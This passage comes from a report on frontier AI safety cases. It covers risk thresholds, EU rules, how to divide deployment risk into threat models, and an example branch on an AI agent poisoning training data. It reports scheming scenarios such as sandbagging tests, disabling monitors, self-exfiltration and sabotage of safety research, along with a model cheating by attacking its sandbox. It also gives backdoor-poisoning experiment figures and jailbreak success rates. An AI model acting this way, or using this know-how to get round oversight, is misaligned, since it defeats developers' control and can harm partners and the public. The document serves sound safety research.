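Finally, a decision-maker can weigh risk against benefit. Refusing to deploy a system also means losing its benefits, which might include a faster search for new medicines. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that Anthropic explicitly weighs the two when it defines its deployment standards. They consider formal cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under great uncertainty, because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. Weighing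 the two is also difficult because the company collects much of the benefit while strangers may bear the risk.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* keeps benefits out of the safety case. Whoever sets the risk threshold considers the benefits beforehand, so the case only has to show that the risk is below the threshold. This is sensible because it stops a developer from answering a bad test result by pointing to expected sales. The standards can also be combined, as in British nuclear practice, which sets absolute limits and applies ALARP in the range between them.

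### The dispute over numbers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* uses a qualitative threshold, that the system poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues argued that nobody could yet reliably assess a frontier model against a numerical limit. Because test results are numbers, placing them beside a numerical threshold would suggest that one could calculate whether the system met it. They admitted that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation but considered it more honest.

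A simple calculation supports their worry. A developer relying on observation alone would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is within the limit of one in ten million per year from the sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues. In practice, the risk estimate has to come from models of how harm could occur and from expert judgement, and both can be badly wrong.

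The objection is that "acceptable" then has no fixed meaning. Two reviewers can agree on every test result and still disagree about the top claim, and nothing in the case would settle their disagreement. A developer under commercial pressure can also see the results first and then decide that they are acceptable. Numbers in the evidence, such as the 0.75% in the agent example, do not prevent this if the case sets no threshold.

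Balesni and colleagues take a position in between. They don't require numerical estimates, which they think would very probably be miscalibrated, but they still organise the argument as a product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. Even without numbers, this shows which probability an argument is meant to make small.

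Most companies instead use capability thresholds, like those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well their targets can defend themselves. Some companies treat crossing a threshold as a reason not to release the model, and others as a trigger for stronger safeguards, which makes their decisions hard to compare.

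The argument against numbers applies more strongly to risk estimates than to risk limits. A rough estimate can be enough to show that a risk is within a limit. If experts put the yearly risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, they have shown that it meets a limit of 1 in 100, but not one of 1 in 10,000. Stating the limit lets readers see whether the estimate is precise enough. It does harm if it leads decision-makers to treat a rough estimate as a measurement, so a safety case has to give the estimate's range and assumptions.

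### Who may set the threshold

Frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, whereas in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The newer governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, relies on risk tiers, safety margins and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It uses figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion to define the size of a severe harm, but its rules for accepting risk don't limit how probable such a harm may be.

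Developers know their systems best, which is a better reason to let them propose a threshold than to let them choose one. How much danger the public should accept is a moral and political question that technical knowledge doesn't settle, and developers have a financial interest in the answer. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that would include the public and other affected groups. A regulator could set the limit, as in aviation, though it would have the same difficulty estimating whether a model met it.

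卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, describes a different way to limit a developer's discretion. Under OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, someone from another team writes a dissenting report on the safety case, and any one of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the run. This makes approval harder to get, but only people inside the company hold a veto.

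### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union also lets developers choose the threshold, but it regulates how they choose it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

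Commitment 4 of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets the rules for accepting risk. For each systemic risk it identifies, a company normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit. It must explain and justify how it will use these criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people or the model itself may get round the safeguards. OpenAI's framework gives an example of such a margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

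Under the Code, a company may proceed only if it judges both each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk to be acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code gives no numerical limit for either judgement and no method for combining the separate risks into an overall one. Companies can express risk estimates as percentages and sums in euros, or in words such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave the overall judgement implicit or omit it. OpenAI's framework, for example, describes a review of the tiers in each risk category but no separate test for overall risk.

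CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies must fix their criteria in advance, because they then can't adjust their tolerance just before a deployment decision. But the Code lets a company update its framework if it records how and why, and companies do revise their rules. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Even if such a revision makes the rules stricter, a reviewer needs to know which version was in force when the company tested the model, and whether the model would have passed under the old one.

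The chapter covers models rather than complete AI systems, although companies must consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee them. A report written under the Code would therefore supply only part of the safety case for the data-preparing agent, because the agent's safety depends on the permissions and monitoring at one particular company.

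### When the claim expires

The claim in the agent example holds for at most one year. Balesni and colleagues assume that the agent's capabilities will not increase significantly during deployment, that its alignment (how far its goals match those its developers intended) will stay the same, and that the monitoring, human review and shutdown process will keep working. If one of these assumptions fails in the third month, the claim loses its support then.

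Many ordinary changes can have this effect. Further training can alter both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Internet access would let the agent send data out or move money in ways the original tests did not cover. More computing power per task can make the same model more capable. Under the Code, any of these changes is grounds for updating the company's report if it is material, and the company must finish the new assessment before putting a deliberately changed model on the market.

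A claim can also expire while the system stays the same. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Code lists causes such as serious incidents and near misses with similar models, and new testing methods that show an earlier assessment to be materially inaccurate. Companies must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification. For their most capable models on the market, they must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They must reassess the framework itself at least once a year.

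Someone has to notice the change and act on it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* includes a revision protocol in its evidence, so the case has to show how the developer will update it when new kinds of attack appear. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines go further for training runs, requiring the company to start a plan for pausing all the runs that depend on a safety case if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate it.

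Renewing a safety case can mean redoing only part of it. If the company gives the data-preparing agent internet access, it has to repeat the simulated attacks with the agent online and check whether the monitors can follow what it does there. The company can keep its analysis of how partners use the finished models if that use has not changed. The Code likewise allows companies to reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

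Stopping a deployment does not always end the risk. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, because other people have copies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* therefore suggests that a case for publishing weights needs more foresight about future threats. The data-preparing agent poses a smaller version of the same problem, because the datasets it produced and the models trained on them remain in use after the company shuts it down.

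## Dividing deployment risk into threat models

After settling the top claim, a safety case author divides it by threat model and gives each threat model its own branch of argument and evidence. This division needs a side-claim that the list of threat models leaves out nothing important. Some ways of dividing the risk make this side-claim easier to support than others.

### Five terms and one attack on a hospital

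People often use "threat model" interchangeably with four related terms. Suppose a criminal with little hacking skill uses a public chatbot to break into a hospital's network through an old scanner and lock the patient records.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | A broad subject area that groups many threats | Cyberattacks |
| Hazard | A property, condition or state that can cause harm | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws |
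| Threat model | Who or what causes a harm, by what route and with what result | An unskilled criminal uses the chatbot to break into a hospital and lock its records |
| Risk pathway | The chain of steps from cause to harm | The criminal gets round the model's refusals, the model writes code that exploits the scanner, and the criminal moves from there to the records system and encrypts it |
| Unacceptable outcome | A result that the case must show to be unlikely enough | Patients die because staff cannot see their records |

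Ziosi and colleagues summarise the international standards that define a hazard. High voltage is a typical example. The standards also recognise other sources of risk that are not harmful in themselves, such as confusion about who has the authority to disconnect the scanner.

A change can eliminate a pathway or a threat model while leaving the unacceptable outcome possible. If the hospital replaces the scanner, that pathway closes, but the threat model remains because the criminal could send staff an infected email instead. If the developer could remove the model's hacking ability, every threat model that relies on it would disappear, but a burst pipe in the server room could still cut staff off from the records.

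Companies use the word "pathway" differently. Some of the pathways in Anthropic's reports are broad enough to count as threat models, and OpenAI uses the word for even broader categories, such as all malicious use of a model for cyberattacks.

### Ways of dividing the risk

Companies commonly divide risk by domain. OpenAI's governance framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, among other areas. This suits the available expertise, because a virologist can judge biological risks and a security engineer can judge cyber risks. But threats in the same domain may have little in common except the damage they cause. For Astra, OpenAI split severe cyber harm into attacks by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps with malicious users, but a misaligned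 model may act without such a request, even during development, before the product has users.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* divides cyber risk more finely, by actor, route and target. Its seven types of actor range from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state. The routes include exploiting software flaws, writing malware and spear phishing (deceiving people with personalised messages). The targets range from ordinary organisations to heavily defended national infrastructure. Each combination is specific enough to suggest a test, but seven actors, three routes and three kinds of target already make 63 combinations.

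Another approach divides risk by outcome. Drawing on work by Joshua Clymer and co-authors (2024), Balesni and colleagues describe a safety case as first specifying the unacceptable outcomes and then arguing that the deployment will not lead to them. A listed outcome counts however it comes about, even by a route nobody has thought of. If the outcome is that an AI system runs code unmonitored, it makes no difference whether the system disabled the monitor or persuaded an employee to switch it off. But whoever writes the safety case still has to rule out the routes, and ruling out a dishonest employee takes different evidence than ruling out a scheming model. Most outcomes therefore also have to be divided by cause.

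For scheming, Balesni and colleagues describe seven scenarios:

1. The system deliberately does badly in tests, so its developer underestimates its hacking ability.
2. It disables its own monitoring or copies its weights to servers it controls.
3. It poisons the training data of a successor.
4. It sabotages research on AI safety.
5. It influences people, for example by persuading its developer's leadership to weaken safety testing.
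6. It develops or spreads a deadly pathogen.
7. It gains unauthorised access to large-scale weapons, such as swarms of armed drones.

Balesni and colleagues present these scenarios as motivating examples and do not claim that the list is complete. The scenarios are divided in several different ways, since the first concerns a method, the sixth a weapon and the seventh a military customer. A system that cheated in its tests could go on to carry out any of the other six. The hospital attack is not on the list because the paper leaves out misuse by people.

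Anthropic's reports on sabotage divide risk by pathway. Sabotage here means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic (2025) analysed nine pathways for its model Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report, which the outside evaluator METR reviewed:

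1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research, meaning deliberately weak work spread over many tasks.
2. Targeted sabotage of particular safety research.
3. Backdoors planted in code for later misaligned models to exploit.
4. Data poisoning that affects the company's later models.
5. Leaks intended to harm the developer.
6. Self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its weights out of the company and operates on its own.
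7. A persistent rogue deployment, in which a model keeps running inside the company without authorisation.
8. Sabotage of research at other AI developers with large resources.
9. Sabotage of decisions within major governments.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 keeps eight of these and drops the leaks. Both reports leave out threats in which people intentionally cause the harm, so neither covers the hospital attack.

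For each pathway in the pilot, Anthropic asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, from its goals and tendencies, from the company's ability to detect and stop bad behaviour, and from anything specific to that pathway. The answers differed between pathways, which a single verdict on "sabotage" would have hidden. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. This is good evidence against a long, secret plan but weak evidence against a single act, such as leaking a document. Anthropic found leaks the hardest to rule out, although they were the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

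These methods can be nested. A broader Anthropic risk report that also covers Opus 4.6 places the sabotage pathways under one threat model and treats risks from automated research as another. A safety case could likewise divide risk by domain, then by actor, and then by pathway.

### The cyber template of 2024, level by level

*Safety case template for frontier AI* is the most detailed early example of dividing risk all the way down to test results. Goemans and colleagues wrote it in 2024, when a developer could still plausibly argue that a frontier model was too weak to help much with cyberattacks. Its inability argument is now mainly of historical interest, but its structure is still useful.

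The top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The next level divides this objective by domain, with a side-claim that the list includes all the major domains and that acceptable risks in each add up to an acceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expected developers to support this side-claim mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments. They treated both levels as outside the template's scope, so they did not work out the support for the broadest claim about completeness.

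The cyber branch then divides into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks use techniques that experts understand and currently observe, so a developer can list them and test for them. Developers can't test for unknown kinds of attack, so the evidence on novel attacks concerns what the developer will do after release. It will monitor the system, its downstream uses and cybercrime more broadly, with help from government agencies, specialist firms and groups that share threat information. The other evidence is the template's revision protocol and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline.

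This half of the cyber branch depends on the company noticing an attack and acting in time, so it is not an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters. The first is that damage may come faster than the company can respond, especially if people are running copies of published weights that it can't switch off. The second is that the company has a strong financial incentive not to withdraw its product.

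They treat the split as complete by definition because conventional and novel are opposites, but the definitions in their appendix leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses "currently unknown methods". A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional would close the gap, but it would make that branch even harder to test.

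The next level divides conventional attacks into risk models, the paper's term for combinations of actor, route and target. The template works through one of them in full, with the claim that the system cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend on the attack. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in security.

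A developer should test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This inference is reasonable if attacks that are hard for people are also hard for models. It is less reliable if a model explains things badly to beginners but saves an expert weeks of searching through code. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so the developer may need a government's help to choose the right risk models.

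Testers can't attack a real power station, so the next level uses proxy tasks instead. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden inside a computer system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. If apprentices using only internet search solve 40% of the first set and non-experts using the AI system solve 25%, the system has not raised the non-experts to the apprentice level on those tasks.

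This comparison is valid only if the exercises resemble the real work and the 40% is an accurate baseline. Goemans and colleagues suggest experiments and expert judgement as evidence, but note that participants in a study may lack a criminal's motivation. Testers under commercial pressure may also choose tasks that the system is bad at.

The lowest levels cover the tests. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the system's help. In an automated evaluation, the system works as an agent with tools, alone or with some human guidance. The template allows for both because a person with some technical skill could build an agent that is more capable than the same person using a chatbot.

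As in the earlier tree about hospital networks, a low score supports the claim only if the testers drew out the system's full ability. Training the system on examples of successful solutions helps show that they did. But a nation state may have better examples, such as a private collection of software flaws, and draw out more ability from the same system. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting the capability thresholds conservatively.

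### What has to replace inability

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it reported that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The earlier date is the important one for a safety case, because an inability argument must show that the system lacks the ability, and it fails as soon as the developer can no longer rule the ability out.

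The later tests left little doubt that, without safeguards, Astra could raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then gave it 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, and Astra found and used two flaws nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

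OpenAI relies on trained refusals, automated classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts to protect against malicious users, rather than on the model being unable to help them. It also limits access to the most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals alone aren't enough to complete this part of the safety case. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, so the other protections have to catch people who keep trying.

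OpenAI guards against unauthorised actions by the model with alignment training and with monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. In one evaluation, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where the models could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is evidence of how Astra behaves in similar situations, but it may behave differently elsewhere, which is partly why OpenAI also uses monitors.

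The upper levels of the 2024 template still apply after this change. A developer still needs to know which actors, routes and targets matter, because the people testing the safeguards have to imitate those actors. At the lower levels, the developer now has to show how much work it takes to get the model's help at all and how soon the company would notice, instead of whether a non-expert with the model can solve the exercises.

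### Arguments that can close a branch

A branch is closed when its argument and evidence are enough to show that the risk from that threat model is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: inability, control and trustworthiness. They also report a fourth from Clymer and co-authors, deference, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Most safety cases so far use the first three.

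An inability argument applies to any actor, because neither a criminal nor a scheming model can use an ability the system doesn't have. Balesni and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument for scheming. The developer can argue that the system is unable to scheme, or that it could scheme but couldn't do unacceptable harm even if nobody tried to stop it.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system is capable of causing harm and relies on safeguards or oversight to prevent it. The evidence comes from testers who try to defeat these measures, imitating the adversary in the threat model. For misuse, they act as a determined user. For scheming, the developer has to assume that the model itself is trying to get past the monitors, so the testers run the monitors against a model instructed to attempt sabotage.

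In an alignment argument, which Goemans and colleagues call an argument from trustworthiness, the developer claims that the system would not do the harmful thing even if it could. The developer can support this claim with tests that would expose a scheming model before deployment, or with reasons to think that training doesn't produce one. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the science too immature for alignment to be a core argument, so they used it only as additional support.

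By 2026, safety cases relied more on alignment. Anthropic bases its case for Opus 4.6 on four general claims. The first is that models from its current training process are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals. The second is that an extensive assessment found no sign of such goals, and the third is that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment. The fourth is that the model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the existing monitoring. Because the last two claims depend on what the model can't do, both the alignment argument and the control argument lose some support as models get better at hiding their goals and planning ahead.

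*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in Anthropic's pilot report, which took six months and information from hundreds of people. The usual plan of resting a case on capability, alignment or control was inadequate for current models. Without monitoring, these models could already do alarming things, so an argument from inability was no longer enough, and arguments from alignment and control were not yet strong enough to replace it. Anthropic therefore had to combine partial arguments for each pathway.

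For misuse, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example safety case from 2025 that connects tests of safeguards to an estimate of risk. A hypothetical developer hires a red team to measure the effort needed to get round an AI assistant's safeguards and misuse it. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, the team can test the parts separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the results into an "uplift model", along with information about the assistant's dangerous capabilities and the likely attackers. The model estimates how far the extra effort would discourage real misuse and how much risk remains.

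The estimate can go out of date quickly, because a criminal can copy a jailbreak from a website in a few minutes even if it took a red team several weeks to find. In the example, the developer therefore has to keep measuring the risk after release, for instance by paying people who report new jailbreaks, and to strengthen the safeguards or change the deployment if the estimate becomes unacceptable. AISI also mentions making society harder to harm, for example by improving the security of critical infrastructure.

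### Completeness, overlap and testability

A good division covers every important threat, has little overlap between its parts and makes each part specific enough to test. An author usually has to trade these qualities against one another.

The easiest way to make the tree cover every threat is to add a branch for "everything else", as the 2024 template does with novel attacks. But that branch is hard to support, because the evidence for it can't come from tests of particular threats. It has to come from monitoring, limited access, gradual release and the ability to shut the system down. An explicit branch is still better than none, since a reviewer can see how much of the case depends on it.

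Overlap between threat models is less dangerous than a gap between them. For example, if a model writes faulty code that makes a safety test too lenient, the incident could count as sabotage of safety research or as a backdoor. Counting it twice makes the estimated risk too high, which is a fairly harmless error. The more serious problem is that the team responsible for each threat model may assume the other team is dealing with it.

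A threat model is testable if its author can name a result that would count against the claim that the risk is acceptable. "Loss of control" is too broad for this, whereas "the agent gets unmonitored access to a training server" is specific enough. But a finer division creates more boundaries where a threat can be missed. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the central challenge for frontier AI safety cases, because the systems are opaque and can do so many things.

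### Searching for missing threats

Engineers in other industries use hazard analysis to search for threats systematically. Goemans and colleagues suggest using two such methods, FMEA and STPA, to support the claim that a list of threats is complete.

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component of a system could fail, along with the cause and effect of each failure and what would catch it. For the data-preparing agent described earlier, one component is the automated monitor. It might crash, miss a harmful output, or flag so many harmless ones that reviewers stop reading carefully. FMEA covers component failures thoroughly but is weaker at identifying accidents in which every component works as intended.

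Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents of that kind. They start with the losses to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, they consider what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it when they shouldn't, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. For example, one control action might be a human reviewer pausing the agent. Suppose reviewers respond to every alert within an hour, as instructed, but the company sends finished datasets to partners after ten minutes. Harmful data can then reach partners before a reviewer pauses the agent, even though the monitor and the reviewer both did their jobs.

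Ziosi and colleagues describe several related methods. In a hazard and operability study, a group applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to think of ways it could deviate from the plan. A fishbone diagram works backwards from a bad event to its possible causes. Published catalogues of AI risks can remind analysts of threats they have overlooked.

None of these methods can prove that a list is complete. An analyst using FMEA examines only the components on the list, and one using STPA only the connections in the diagram. If nobody knows that the agent can reach a certain server, that connection won't be in the diagram. Ziosi and colleagues add that the methods were developed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose AI lacks. They also cite Koessler and Schuett (2023), who warn that a catalogue of risks can look more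 complete than it is. Databases of past incidents are also biased, because they depend on voluntary reports and tend to contain incidents that attracted public attention.

Real use can reveal threats that the analysis missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests. This supports releasing a model gradually, with few users at first and while the company can still withdraw it. It is also evidence against treating a list of threats as finished at deployment.

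### Combined threats and plain mistakes

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found gaps of this kind in Google DeepMind's published division of threats. The company's safety framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. Its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming and describes three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers found no argument that these were the only threats that mattered, and no sign that the company had used a recognised method of hazard analysis.

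One gap is a combination of misuse and misalignment. Suppose a dishonest employee switches off an agent's monitoring to hide a small fraud, and the agent, which has goals of its own, uses the opportunity to copy its weights to an outside server. A typical misuse branch assumes that the model does at most what the user asks, while a typical misalignment branch assumes that the staff are honest and the monitoring is on. Both branches could be well supported without covering this case.

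Plain mistakes are another gap. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure involved deception. An AI agent with permission to release updates could cause similar damage by accident, and testing its ability to deceive people would not reveal this risk.

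Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also describe a pathway in which employees hand over more work to a reliable model and check less of it, until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a problem or intervene. This can happen without any single mistake, and even if the model is well aligned throughout. DeepMind researchers have written about mistakes and about risks that arise from many AI systems interacting, but the company's framework covers neither.

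Anthropic includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in its description of the sabotage threat, but three of its four general claims concern dangerous goals. A model without such goals can still release a faulty update. Addressing that risk requires evidence about the model's reliability and about the checks that any change has to pass, whoever wrote it.

An author can also narrow the top claim. DeepMind's top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Read literally, this includes harm from accidents and misuse, but most of the paper discusses only scheming. A claim limited to scheming would need a much shorter list of threats, but whoever decides on deployment would then need separate cases for misuse, mistakes and combinations of threats, and would have to check that each case existed.

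## One branch in full: the risk that an AI agent poisons training data

Balesni and colleagues work out the data poisoning branch of their safety case in detail. Everything in it is hypothetical, including the company, the agent, the test results and all the percentages, and the outline omits the evidence a real case would need. But it gives enough figures and assumptions for a reader to check whether the conclusion follows from them.

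The threat is that the data-preparing agent deliberately corrupts a dataset it builds for one of the company's partners. In the paper's example, the dataset is meant to teach a model to copy invoices into spreadsheets. The agent alters a small part of it so that the trained model sends some of the partner's payments to an account that later copies of the agent could use. Balesni and colleagues use this theft as a proxy for the agent's general ability to carry out long-term plans in secret.

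Developers now have to address the same threat in practice. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the pathways, as did its reports on earlier models.

### Evidence from poisoning experiments

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger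 phrase appeared. A hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on is called a backdoor.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

These results concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns mostly from web text. The agent in the safety case works on fine-tuning, so another experiment in the same paper is closer to this case. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, regardless of the size of the set.

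This makes it hard to protect a large dataset by reading a sample of it. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one. If 90 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance falls to about 9%. In both cases, the reviewer still has to recognise the example as harmful.

Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and nearly eliminated them in one fine-tuning test. This is somewhat reassuring if the poison enters early, but less so if it comes from the data-preparing agent, whose dataset may be the last thing a model trains on before a partner receives it. The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product.

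Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in the victim's own files, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare trigger that the attacker has to plant, the largest agent did so for only 10.5% of prompts.

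Allowing 32 tries makes these percentages much higher. If tries were independent and all prompts equally hard, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce 92.7%. But an agent at work may meet a trigger many times, so the higher figure is relevant too. Hu and colleagues also used a large amount of poison, about 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents of the earlier study. When they cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, some attacks on the largest model still succeeded.

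The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger. A partner who tested a model like this on ordinary invoices would probably find nothing wrong.

Inspecting the data may not help either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden preference, such as fondness for a particular country, from one model to others through ordinary-looking fine-tuning examples. The effect survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including some that assumed full knowledge of the attack. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected it. Unlike with the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. This would hinder an outsider who can plant only a few documents, but not the agent preparing the data, because it produces the whole dataset.

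*RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026) reports the closest test of an agent in this position. Frontier agents working on a successor's training were told to install an unwanted property in it, and they did so in 135 of 374 runs (36%). They succeeded most often where they wrote or chose the training data.

People decided to poison the data in all these experiments, so the results make it credible that an agent could carry out such an attack but don't show that one would do so on its own initiative. The likely damage is also in dispute. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lists misaligned AI systems, hackers and employees as possible poisoners. It says such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A stolen payment is far from a catastrophe, but an agent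 that could arrange one unnoticed might also be able to tamper with a more important model.

### Three factors and two failed inability arguments

Written as a formula, the three-part product that Balesni and colleagues use for the risk from scheming is:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × P(AI causes an unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

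The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability covers the system's whole lifecycle. If the three values were 90%, 20% and 50%, the risk would be 9%. If better oversight cut the last value to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.18%, even though the agent was as able and as likely to scheme as before. A developer can therefore make its case by showing that any one of the three is very small. The developer in the example tries two inability arguments before it turns to oversight.

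The first argument is that the agent cannot scheme. To scheme, it would have to realise that people with other goals can interfere with its own, and then decide to play along, escape their oversight or change what they want. One of the paper's proposed tests for this ability gives a model a goal and evidence that its developers want something else. The model passes if it follows the developers' goal when it appears to be in training and its own goal when it appears to be deployed.

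In the example, the developer fine-tunes the model on a random half of such tests and then runs the other half, so that the model has less opportunity to hide what it can do. The model does well on most tests of scheming in which its reasoning is visible, and it shows a basic ability to disguise that reasoning. The argument fails because the agent works for long periods without a person watching, though visible reasoning might be tolerable if somebody always read it.

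The second argument is that the agent could not do serious harm even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. The developer again trains the model on half the tests and examines it on the rest. It also looks for early signs that the model could resist this training, and finds resistance unlikely. The model shows dangerous capabilities on many of the tests, including tests of data poisoning. The developer then simulates the real job and instructs the agent to carry out the payment attack, and the agent succeeds about 50% of the time.

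A 50% failure rate is weak evidence that the agent can't poison training data, because it will build many datasets and could try with each one. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 75% after two and about 97% after five. The simulation may also understate the agent's ability, since the simulated agent had to attack when told, whereas a real schemer could choose when to attack. The developer therefore can't argue that the agent is unable to poison the data, and has to show that its safeguards would stop the agent.

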